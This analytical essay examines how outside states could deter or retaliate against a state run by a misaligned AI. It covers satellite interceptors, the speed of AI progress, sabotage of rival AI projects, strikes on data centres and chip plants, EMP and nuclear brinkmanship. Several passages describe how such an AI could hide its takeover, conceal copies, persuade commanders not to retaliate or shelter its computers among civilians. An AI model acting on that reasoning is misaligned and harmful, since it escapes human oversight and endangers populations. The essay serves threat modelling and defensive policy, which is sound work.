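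Those governments could attack the satellites, which follow predictable paths in low orbit and are within reach of missiles fired from the ground. Destroying the satellites over one launch site would open a gap, but others would soon move into it, so the retaliating state would have to time its launch carefully. This would be very difficult for a submarine crew that had lost contact with its government. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites for longer by damaging their electronics, but it would also damage the satellites of countries not involved in the war.

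Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call interceptors in orbit an "expensive yet brittle defense" and argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. This objection is strong when the enemy is prepared, but weaker after a surprise attack, which might have destroyed many of the weapons the victim would have used against the satellites.

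Interceptors in orbit can also be used to attack. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was the first publicly known test of this kind, and it is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. American officials worry that China could use such weapons against their satellites. An AI-run state could use its interceptors to destroy a rival's warning satellites at the start of a first strike, then use the rest against any surviving missiles.

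The test shows that China is working on the technology, but hitting a single missile at a time China chose is far easier than watching the whole Earth. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that covering every place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

### Weapons that avoid missile defence

Nuclear weapons can also arrive on cruise missiles, which have engines like those of an aircraft and fly close to the ground. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* notes that the systems protecting the United States from ballistic missiles are ill-suited to stopping cruise missiles. Fighter aircraft and short-range defences can shoot them down if they are detected in time, but hills and the curve of the Earth hide low-flying objects from radars on the ground. An AI-run state would need a separate network of sensors and interceptors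 to find and destroy them.

A glide vehicle launches on a rocket, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, changing direction. It spends much of its flight too low for interceptors designed to work in space, and the defence cannot easily predict where it will land. But Pimpale's constellation might be able to stop it during the rocket's boost phase, before it separates.

That constellation would be useless against Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has developed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Even at 100 km an hour, Poseidon would take more than two days to travel 5,000 km. This would make it a poor first-strike weapon, but retaliation does not have to be quick. A fast torpedo is noisy, so an AI-run state with good underwater sensors might hear it coming. Poseidon could reach only targets near the coast, and an AI could put its most important equipment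 inland.

All these weapons would still have to survive the first strike. Their main value to the outside states is that they force the AI-run state to build several different defences, any of which might fail. The AI-run state could concentrate on a single defence against a country that relied entirely on ballistic missiles.

A government could avoid having to get nuclear weapons past missile defences by hiding them near their targets before a war. However, the weapons would be far from the government's control, so someone might steal them or set them off without permission, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent. They would also be awkward as a deterrent, because the AI-run state would have to believe they existed, but a more convincing description of them would make the AI search harder.

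## Whether threatened states could adapt in time

Most of the sensors and interceptors described so far would take years to build, and the threatened states would adapt in the meantime. Winter-Levy doubts that a disarming strike will become practical, while Pimpale thinks it might. But they agree that the outcome depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into working weapons and how quickly the threatened states respond.

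### Windows of vulnerability

If the leader moves faster than its rivals, their arsenals become easier to destroy until they adapt. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls such periods windows of vulnerability. They can open because AI progresses very fast, or because a government reacts slowly for political or bureaucratic reasons.

Let *F* be the time the leader needs to put a new capability into service, *N* the time before a rival notices, and *R* the time the rival then needs to respond. The window lasts

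*N* + *R* − *F*,

and if the result is zero or less, no window opens. The figures in the table are invented.

| New capability | *F* | *N* | *R* | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years | None: the rival is ready a year early |
| The same interceptors, but the rival's government cannot agree what to do | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing images | 3 months | 2 years | 6 months | 2 years and 3 months |

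Of the three, the software opens the longest window, although it is by far the easiest for the rival to counter. The window would stay open if the rival never noticed the software.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because progress was slow. Missiles improved one component at a time, which gave each side time to protect its weapons. If the United States had owned modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Soviet forces did have a window of vulnerability later, while the navy was slow to make its submarines quieter, but Winter-Levy thinks it was never wide enough for a disarming strike.

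An attacker that expects its rivals to adapt is also under pressure to act soon. The patient AI in an earlier example put off its attack because its chance of success would rise from 60 to 95 per cent in five years. If it expected its rivals to adapt within two years, waiting might lower its chances, and it would have a reason to attack at once.

### Gains that rivals can and cannot see

Rivals can count a state's satellites, and it cannot easily hide a large network of sensors at sea from the navies that sail there. Winter-Levy expects such build-ups to give threatened states more time to adapt, because they can see what they have to counter. But other governments might not notice if an AI became able to locate missile launchers in images and intercepted signals that its country already collected, because nothing would change outside its data centres.

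Pimpale describes a choice between a covert build-up and a public one. A covert build-up gives the rival no reason to prepare, and allows deceptions such as putting nuclear weapons in orbit disguised as a data centre, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty. But one spy could ruin the plan, and it has to end in a nuclear war that might go wrong. A public build-up might make the rival give in without a fight, but it would also show the rival's engineers what they had to defeat.

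A misaligned AI would probably favour secrecy, because it would lose less in a war than a government would and might want to hide that it was in charge. It could secretly improve its sonar analysis and malware, but it could not put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed. An attack that relied only on hidden advances would therefore have no large missile defence to intercept any missiles it missed.

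### Two to five years, starting when?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a big enough lead in AI could be ready to launch a disarming strike in two to five years. The estimate is for a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, in which AI progress has continued at about its recent pace.

Progress has since sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over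 the next year.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and problems in weapon design often lack them.

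Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used METR's figures to shorten their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before this update, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

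If a sufficient lead appeared in 2027 instead of 2035, Pimpale's two to five years would end between 2029 and 2032, and governments that had planned for the later dates would lose eight years of preparation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave their interview in November 2025, before this evidence existed, but Lalwani said in it that very fast progress could change the calculation.

A superhuman AI researcher would not automatically be a superhuman rocket engineer, and faster research does not by itself create a lead. If every leading laboratory speeds up equally, the gap between them in months stays the same, but each month contains more progress. Earlier in 2026, Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months. If the pace doubled, a lead of that length would represent as much progress as 14 months did before. Pimpale also thinks leads may grow, because a laboratory with better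 AI can use it to do better research, and because governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

### Delays that remain physical

Even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up weapons research, Pimpale argues, because it would be waiting for people to run experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *s* of a programme's time goes on desk work, and AI does that work *k* times faster, the programme takes

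(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of its original time. Take a five-year programme with three years of desk work and two years of testing, manufacture and launches. AI that did the desk work ten times faster would cut the total to 2.3 years. AI that did it 20 times faster would save only another eight weeks, and no amount of desk work could bring the total below two years. The acceleration at Anthropic may therefore bring forward the start of a build-up much more than it shortens one.

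Putting anything in orbit takes a lot of physical work. Launching 25,000 interceptors a year, at 50 to a rocket, would take 500 launches, or nearly ten a week. Each rocket needs a pad, fuel and an inspection. Capable robots could speed up some of this work, but only once they were in the factories.

Testing can also give a programme away. One American design from the 1980s, an X-ray laser for shooting down missiles, drew its power from a nuclear explosion. The United States, Russia and China have not tested a nuclear weapon since the 1990s, according to Pimpale, so testing such a laser now would alert everyone. Pimpale has more confidence in solid-state lasers, because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground in ordinary air. These lasers might help a defence tell warheads from decoys. An AI with little time would probably favour weapons of this kind, which it could develop quickly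 and mostly indoors.

Slow institutions would delay the rivals more than the AI-run state. The rivals' generals would first have to believe the threat was real, and their parliaments would then have to approve the funding.

### More weapons and higher alert

The simplest response is to build more nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union learned of American plans for missile defence, it looked for ways around the defences and built more weapons, eventually exceeding America's stockpile. Pimpale thinks the same approach would work for a while, because even a country without advanced AI knows how to make warheads and missiles.

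According to Pimpale, past arms races ended because both sides found them about equally ruinous. AI could remove that symmetry. Suppose an attacker had to spend $10 to cancel $1 of its rival's weapons, and that cost halved every year. After a little over three years, the two sides would be spending equal amounts. From then on, each weapon the rival added would cost it more than the attacker would spend to cancel it. If the attacker's costs instead stopped falling after a fourfold drop, it would still have to spend $2.50 to cancel $1 of weapons.

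Raising the alert level works faster because it uses weapons a state already has. It also helps against gains that nobody can see, provided the state keeps the alert level high at all times.

Permanent alert raises the risk of accidents. Winter-Levy points out that launchers driving faster to avoid attack are more accident-prone, and that commanders may cut back on communications for fear of interception. If, to take invented figures, high alert raised the yearly chance of an accidental launch from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance over 20 years would rise from 2 to 18 per cent. A government might accept the added risk during a crisis, but would find it much harder to justify year after year when the breakthrough it feared might not have happened.

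Like automatic retaliation, delegating launch authority to more commanders makes an accidental war more likely, but it also makes deception harder. An AI would have to talk every commander with that authority out of retaliating, not just the president. If it had a 95 per cent chance of persuading each of 100 commanders, and each decided independently, it would persuade them all less than 1 per cent of the time.

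A threatened state could make itself more vulnerable by adding AI to its nuclear command systems, because this would give a more capable AI more software to attack. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), fear of being left behind may push a state to integrate more AI.

A state that no longer trusted its missiles might threaten its enemy with radioactive fallout instead. Pimpale considers bombs packed with cobalt, which would produce fallout with a half-life of about five years. The state would detonate them on its own territory, and most of the fallout would land nearby and kill its own people. A distant enemy might lose anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of people. That would probably deter a human government, but an AI that no longer needed people or farms would have much less to fear.

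### Treaties with a leader that expects to get stronger

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war harms both sides, there should usually be a bargain they both prefer to fighting. Bargaining can still fail if one side cannot commit to keeping its promises, if the sides hide their strength or intentions, or if they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Pimpale applies this argument to a country with a growing lead in AI and thinks commitment is the hardest problem, because the leading country could break a treaty later from a stronger position.

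The leader would also demand a lot. If it expects that in three years it could take 60 per cent of what is in dispute, it has little reason to settle for 30 per cent now. Pimpale suggests that the weaker state might have to offer minerals, access to its markets or its claims in space. These terms would look shockingly unfair while the two sides still seemed nearly equal, but Pimpale thinks the weaker state should accept them because later offers would be worse.

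To make the promise believable, Pimpale proposes that the leader put up collateral, such as its previous generation of missile designs or the weights of an AI model. The other side would receive this collateral if the leader cheated. AI inspectors could examine secret sites, and the two governments could then erase the inspectors' memories.

Taking model weights as collateral and relying on AI inspectors would work much better with a human government than with an AI-run state. The weights might belong to an AI closely related to the one that the outside states were trying to restrain, and an inspector built by the AI-run state might be loyal to it. Outside states could still enforce limits on things they can count for themselves, such as satellites and interceptors, but a treaty of that kind would slow only the visible part of a build-up.

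### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The responses described so far all leave the leader's AI running. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how rivals could act earlier, under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's summary, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, so they would stop it by force. They could launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or even bomb its computers and power supply. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing ahead.

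Critics have questioned whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make the world more stable and whether governments could agree on red lines. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that building superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict with or without MAIM. It argues that, with the right measures, governments could turn their impulse to sabotage one another into stable deterrence.

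That reply does not solve the problem of red lines. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, internal data and interviews with staff, but its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The available methods for delaying a rival's AI project are either weak or very dangerous. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay a project by months. In 2024, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently sabotaged colleagues' training runs for months to get more computing power. A government could do more than one intern, though it would probably face tighter security. Missile strikes would do more damage, but the target country could not tell from its warning systems whether the missiles were nuclear. Many American data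 centres are in northern Virginia, so an attack on them could look like an attempt to kill the leadership in Washington. Pimpale suggests building data centres in remote places to reduce this risk.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would help much less once an AI already ran a state. Bombing data centres mainly disrupts the training of new models, and Pimpale notes that existing ones need relatively little compute to run. The AI would also command the forces that answered the attack, and it could sabotage its rivals' projects in return. Outside states might still slow the training of its successors. Pimpale expects intelligence services to prefer stealing secrets to sabotage most of the time, but stealing this AI's secrets would become hazardous because the stolen weights might be a copy of the AI itself.

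To prevent the takeover, threatened states would have to sabotage the project while humans still controlled it. At that stage, it might look like an ordinary commercial project to everyone, including the government about to lose control of it.

### What the extra time is worth

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly delays an attack, and that the delay is useful only to a state with advanced AI of its own. The attacker waits as long as it is unsure that a strike would work. The defender uses that time to protect its weapons better, which keeps the attacker unsure for longer. The essay predicts that China could keep this up against the United States, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers could not.

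Winter-Levy is more hopeful about states without the best AI, because so many countermeasures are simple. How long a countermeasure would stay effective depends on how it works. In the earlier example of mobile launchers, a country had 900 dummies and the attacker's software mistook half of them for real launchers, so the attacker faced 450 false targets. If the software's error rate halved every year, the country would need 1,800 dummies after one year and 28,800 after five to maintain 450 false targets, so dummies would protect it for a few years at most.

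Other simple measures work without deceiving the attacker. If a launcher drives into a tunnel with ten exits and its crew rolls a die to choose one, no analysis of satellite images can predict where it will come out. The attacker has to watch all ten exits or get a sensor into the tunnel. A submarine moving slowly in deep water gives off a weak signal no matter how well the attacker analyzes it, and a prime minister's letter in a safe can't be hacked. A state with poor AI could go on using measures like these for a long time, so the claim that its extra time would be useless is too strong. But they would protect only its weapons, and its economy could still fall further behind.

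A threatened state also does not have to develop the AI itself. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* allows that China might supply Russia with computing power and advanced models. If everyone knew that an AI had taken over the United States, China would have a much stronger reason to do this than it has now, and Britain and France might want the same help. If the takeover stayed secret, Britain and France might keep using American models in their defence ministries while they debated whether to send a second submarine to sea.

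## What nuclear retaliation could take from an AI

Threatened states could also change what they aim at. An AI that doesn't care about its cities still needs computers, electricity and factories, and missiles can destroy those too. Some American planners faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when they stopped believing that Soviet leaders valued their own population above everything else.

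### Targeting what Soviet leaders valued

James Schlesinger, an economist who became US defense secretary in 1973, thought American analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared American values. Soviet spending suggested he was right. Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, notes that air defence took 15 per cent of Soviet military spending in the 1960s, and underground command centres took 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. Balzer concludes that Soviet leaders cared most about the survival of their regime and their control of the country.

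Schlesinger wanted to threaten what Soviet leaders were protecting. He asked whether the United States should threaten to hit ethnic Russians, who were less than half of the Soviet population, and let other peoples take over. His 1974 guidance also aimed to slow Soviet recovery after a war by doing moderate damage to about 70 per cent of the industry that supported the war effort.

*Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, July 1980) shifted the emphasis away from recovery. Carter wanted any adversary to see that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory". The first response would mainly target military forces and the systems that controlled them. American forces could attack the means of political control and general industry at the same time, or hold those attacks back as a further threat.

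The officials behind the policy disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes an April 1979 meeting where Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, agreed that the threat to the population deterred Moscow most, but Harold Brown, the defense secretary, disagreed. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, later warned that Washington might be reading too much into Soviet military writings about winning a nuclear war, since American writings could give Moscow the same impression. Research after the Cold War suggests that Shulman was right and that Soviet leaders knew neither side could win.

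Balzer considers Schlesinger's approach a success because it pushed the Soviet Union into spending more on defences than it could afford. That is evidence that the approach exhausted the Soviet Union, but much weaker evidence that the new targets deterred Soviet leaders better than the old ones.

Critics also thought the policy was dangerous. *Tilting Toward Thanatos*, an academic article, calls the policy's assumptions implausible and contradictory. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to stop the war if American missiles destroyed the Soviet command centres. Shulman feared that Soviet leaders would feel more vulnerable, which would make the nuclear balance less stable.

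Stone's and Shulman's objections are at least as strong when the opponent is an AI. If missiles destroy the computers that run it, nobody may be able to order its submarines and drones to stop fighting. An AI that sees other states aiming at its computers has much the same reason to strike first as one that expects humans to shut it down.

Outside states would know even less about a misaligned AI's values than Washington knew about Moscow's. But they might not need to know its ultimate goals, because almost any large goal requires computing power, electricity and machines. They could also watch what it spent the most to protect, although an AI that expected this could build expensive defences around things it didn't need.

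### Data centres

AI computing is concentrated in fairly few places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a research collection based on satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the largest sites are American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the top 60 sites are in China.

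These sites are easy to destroy. A warhead has to land almost on top of a missile silo to destroy it, but a 100-kiloton warhead exploding in the air would wreck ordinary buildings up to about 3 km away, so an old, inaccurate missile would be good enough.

The number of warheads would matter more than their accuracy. The average site in Epoch AI's research has about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If each of the 64 warheads on a Russian submarine destroyed a different American site of that size, the strike would eliminate about a third of the world's AI computing power and over 40 per cent of the United States'.

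A handful of warheads would achieve much less. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million, so destroying five sites as large as Colossus 2 would remove about 13 per cent. An AI might accept that loss, although losing five large cities would be a catastrophe for any human government. A state that relies on a few surviving warheads to deter human leaders would therefore need many more to deter an AI that valued only its computers.

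The AI could also make better use of whatever survived. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced AI. After an attack, an AI-run state could stop all other uses and give the AI all the computing power that was left. If the AI normally used 30 per cent of the country's computing power and missiles destroyed half of the total, it could still have more than before.

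An AI that took over China would start with less computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost at $6.4 billion. China also has many smaller sites that an AI could fall back on. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) puts the number of "hyperscale and large" data centres at 633 in 2023, though many were presumably for ordinary computing.

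Target lists would quickly go out of date. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Intelligence services probably know of many sites that Epoch AI has not mapped, but a submarine crew cut off from its government would have only the list it took to sea.

### Chips and electricity

Rebuilding a large AI site would take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, judging by the construction times in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, so replacing 99 sites that Epoch AI has measured, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, would cost about $600 billion.

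New buildings are useless without chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chip plants add as much computing power in seven months as the world had at the start. If missiles destroy a share *x* of existing computing power and a share *s* of chip production survives, the number of months needed to return to the pre-war total is

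7 × log₂(1 + *x*/*s*).

| Computing power destroyed | Chip production destroyed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 months |
| 90% | None | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 50% | 10 months |
| 90% | 90% | 23 months |
| 90% | All | Not until new plants open |

These times are optimistic for the AI, because they depend on the surviving plants expanding at the pre-war pace and on the AI having buildings and electricity for the new chips. Still, they show why the plants would be a better target than the data centres. A new plant normally takes several years to build and equip, and an attack on an existing one would also kill many of the engineers who knew how to run it.

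The United States gets most of its advanced AI chips from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Foreign suppliers could therefore stop an AI-run United States from replacing chips lost in a nuclear war by cutting off sales. The AI would have good reason to build its own chip industry or seize Taiwan's before starting such a war, and outside states could watch for either move.

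China makes its own AI chips, but in small numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's. A shortage of memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An AI in control of China would have fewer computers to lose, but it would have more trouble replacing any that were destroyed.

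*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with the growth of data centres. An attack on power stations or the grid could therefore stop many computers without hitting them directly.

That weakness may shrink as more data centres get their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identifies 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for such plants. A site with its own plant can keep running when the public grid fails, so an attack on the grid would increasingly hurt people more than computers. Most of these plants would still need gas from long pipelines, which are much harder to defend than a single building.

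### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The first part of the pulse is very fast and creates high voltages in wires and circuits. A later, slower part can damage the power grid. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers whether the United States could use such explosions as a last resort against an AI that had spread around the world.

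At its strongest, the pulse could reach 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a 1 cm antenna, enough to ruin small components. Larger bombs would barely increase this peak. A bomb must generally explode below 100 km to produce the peak on the ground, and only about 100,000 square km, an area the size of South Korea, would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, but how long is unknown.

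The 64 warheads on a Russian submarine could cover up to about four-fifths of the mainland, at about 100,000 square km each. It is much less certain that they would disable the AI. Many large data centres resemble windowless buildings with metal siding, which reduce the pulse tenfold and would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the effect without setting off a real pulse.

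The AI might know better than its enemies how much damage a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would do to its servers. It could expose them to artificial pulses, find out which ones failed and add shielding. If it then judged that it would lose little, the threat of retaliation would not deter it, even if outside states believed it would.

The electromagnetic pulse would more reliably disable the power grid, but people depend on the grid too. Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI restored itself from backups and used shielded robots, the attack would mainly cripple its human opponents. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

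Outside states retaliating against one country would need fewer explosions than Vermeer's worldwide attack, and could spare most of their own equipment. The electromagnetic pulse would still cross borders, so an attack on the United States could black out parts of Canada and Mexico. One military advantage is that the warheads would explode before terminal defences had much chance to stop them.

Vermeer sets aside ordinary strikes on computers and power supplies because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. Such strikes look more practical against an AI that runs mainly in one country. Blast also damages a data centre much more reliably than an electromagnetic pulse does.

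### Surviving copies and surviving capacity

Nuclear missiles would not reliably erase the AI itself, because it could hide thousands of copies. But a stored copy cannot do anything without computers to run on, and an AI that governs a great power needs a great many computers.

Suppose each running instance of the AI needs eight H100 chips. Colossus 2 could run about 145,000 instances, while a bunker with 800 chips could run 100. If every large site were destroyed, the AI would survive in the bunker, but 100 instances could not direct an army and an economy as the AI did before. Getting back to 145,000 would take about six years if its computing power doubled every seven months, a rate that assumes all the world's chip plants are still working.

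Hiding 100 instances would be easy. At the Horinger site's ratio of power to computing, their 800 chips would need less than 2 megawatts, which a large diesel generator can supply. A site with a million chips needs hundreds of megawatts or more, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The AI could put the chips under a mountain, but it would still have to release the heat outside. Epoch AI uses visible cooling equipment to estimate the power of sites such as Horinger. The AI could therefore harden its main computers much more easily than it could hide them, but missiles could still hit the cooling equipment outside.

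Losing time could harm even a patient AI, because other states might overtake it. Suppose an AI-run United States had three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, lost all of it and spent three years rebuilding. If the rest of the world kept doubling its own computing power every seven months, it would end up with nearly 12 times what the United States had before the war. A nuclear war would probably lower that figure by damaging those countries and their chip supplies too. But the threat of falling behind would apply even if the AI didn't value any particular building or person. In the earlier decision rule, it would raise the value the AI itself put on its losses.

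The threat would be weaker if the AI already ran on computers abroad. Governments could switch off copies on their own territory if they could recognise them. They could also try to cut the AI off from its copies by disrupting the internet or disconnecting cables. Vermeer doubts this would fully work, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Cutting connections would also disrupt services that people need.

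Cutting connections inside the AI-run state might achieve more. In 1979 American officials planned to discuss targeting that would "regionalize" the Soviet Union. Destroying an AI-run state's main communication hubs could leave its data centres unable to coordinate, and might give people in some regions a chance to take back control. Soviet leaders had reason to fear losing regions in this way, and so would an AI that governs millions of people against their will. It would have less to fear once robots had replaced its police and soldiers.

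The AI's armed forces are a less promising target, because after a first strike it would have fired many of its missiles, and its submarines and aircraft might be far from their bases. Hitting shipyards and airfields would make it harder for the AI to fight the remaining nuclear states, but would not stop it from rebuilding.

Automation would also let the AI do without the engineers and repair crews who now keep data centres running. It could stockpile chips, open plants in more places and spread its computers among thousands of smaller sites, including some outside the country. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, a news digest, reports that Panthalassa has raised $250 million for floating data centres in the Pacific, and that Elon Musk is promoting data centres in space. Computers in orbit are easy to see, but attacking them takes different weapons from attacking data centres on the ground.

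Threats to computing power would therefore be most effective soon after a takeover, when outside states would know least about what they were facing.

### The cost to people

Even an attack aimed only at computers would kill many of the people living under the AI. A 100-kiloton explosion would wreck buildings across about 30 square km. An area that size contains about 1,500 people in countryside with 50 people per square km, and 45,000 in a suburb with 1,500 per square km. For 64 warheads, the total would be about 100,000 people in countryside or nearly 3 million in suburbs, before counting deaths from fire, fallout and the loss of electricity. The clusters of data centres in northern Virginia are in suburbs of this kind.

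Attacks on buried computers would also produce heavy fallout, because the warheads would have to explode at or below the surface. The wind could carry radioactive soil into countries that had no part in the war.

Smoke could do far more harm than fallout. Burning cities send up soot, and if enough of it reaches the stratosphere, it blocks sunlight for years and causes crops to fail, an effect called nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and that even 100 small weapons exploding over Indian and Pakistani cities could starve about 250 million. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires in a war of that size and concluded that much less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate.

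An attack on isolated data centres would probably start smaller fires than an attack on the same number of cities, so it should carry less risk of nuclear winter. That is a strong argument for targeting them. But retaliation might extend beyond data centres, and the AI might fire its remaining missiles at cities in return.

Nuclear winter would also be a poor way to punish an AI, which needs electricity but not food. The Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will provide less than 20 per cent of the energy from data centres' planned private power supplies by 2032, so weaker sunlight would hardly affect those supplies. Nuclear winter would harm an AI that still needed human workers, but only after harming the workers.

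Where the AI built its data centres would therefore affect how many people retaliation killed. Pimpale's proposal to put them in remote places would save lives here too. An AI that wanted protection would instead build them in the middle of large cities, as close as possible to the people foreign governments would least want to kill.

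## Who would back down in a nuclear crisis with an AI-run state

An AI-run state would have its own nuclear weapons. Other states could threaten its computers and power stations, and it could threaten their cities. If it could not disarm those states, the outcome of a serious dispute would depend on which side gave way first.

### Raising a shared risk

Brinkmanship means trying to win a dispute by raising the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Schelling's example, which Schwartz and Horowitz retell, is two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. Putting nuclear forces on alert works the same way.

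Robert Powell, an American political scientist, built mathematical models of such contests in the 1980s. In a typical version, a government can back down, attack, or raise the risk slightly and leave the next decision to its opponent. A government's resolve is the greatest risk it will accept, which was *V* / (*V* + *L*) in the earlier crisis model.

Crises happen because governments don't know each other's resolve. If they did, the less resolved one would back down at once. Holding out makes a government look more resolved, but a less resolved one can hold out for a while as a bluff. The more resolved side can therefore lose, and war can start by accident while each side waits for the other to back down.

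Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority can run greater risks because it would suffer less in a war, but Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. An AI-run state might have the advantage Kroenig describes even with the smaller arsenal, because it would care less about what its enemy's missiles destroyed.

### Which side would run the greater risk

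The table uses the invented losses from the earlier comparison of decision-makers, in which an outside government would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The last column shows how many times more a disputed concession must be worth to that government than to its opponent for the two sides to be equally resolved.

| Who runs the opposing state | Its loss in a nuclear war | Times more the concession must be worth to the outside government |
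|---|---|---|
| Human government | 100 | 1 |
| AI that still needs human workers | 50 | 2 |
| AI that barely values people | 12 | 8 |
| The same AI, if it can restore itself from copies | 5 | 20 |

An AI that barely valued people would run a 20 per cent risk of war for something worth as little as 3 units to it. A human government would run that risk only for something worth at least 25, such as its own territory. The AI would therefore be more willing to risk war in most disputes over things that both sides valued equally. Missile defences would increase this advantage by further reducing the AI's losses. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy notes that supporters of damage limitation think it makes threats to escalate more credible for this reason.

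A government fighting for survival could be just as stubborn. If it believed that the AI would kill its people even if it gave way, it would lose nothing more by risking war. Most governments would be less certain. If a government thought that giving way would raise the chance of its country's eventual destruction by 30 percentage points, and that such destruction would be as bad as nuclear war, it should accept up to a 30 per cent risk of war to avoid giving way. But a small concession might raise the chance of destruction by only one point, so the AI would still do better to make small demands.

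The AI might also back down because it can wait. Suppose it expects to get the same concession in ten years and discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a year. By backing down now, it would lose only about 1 per cent of the concession's value. For a concession worth 3 units, the highest risk it would accept falls from 20 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. This holds only if the opportunity will return and the AI does not expect to be removed from power while it waits.

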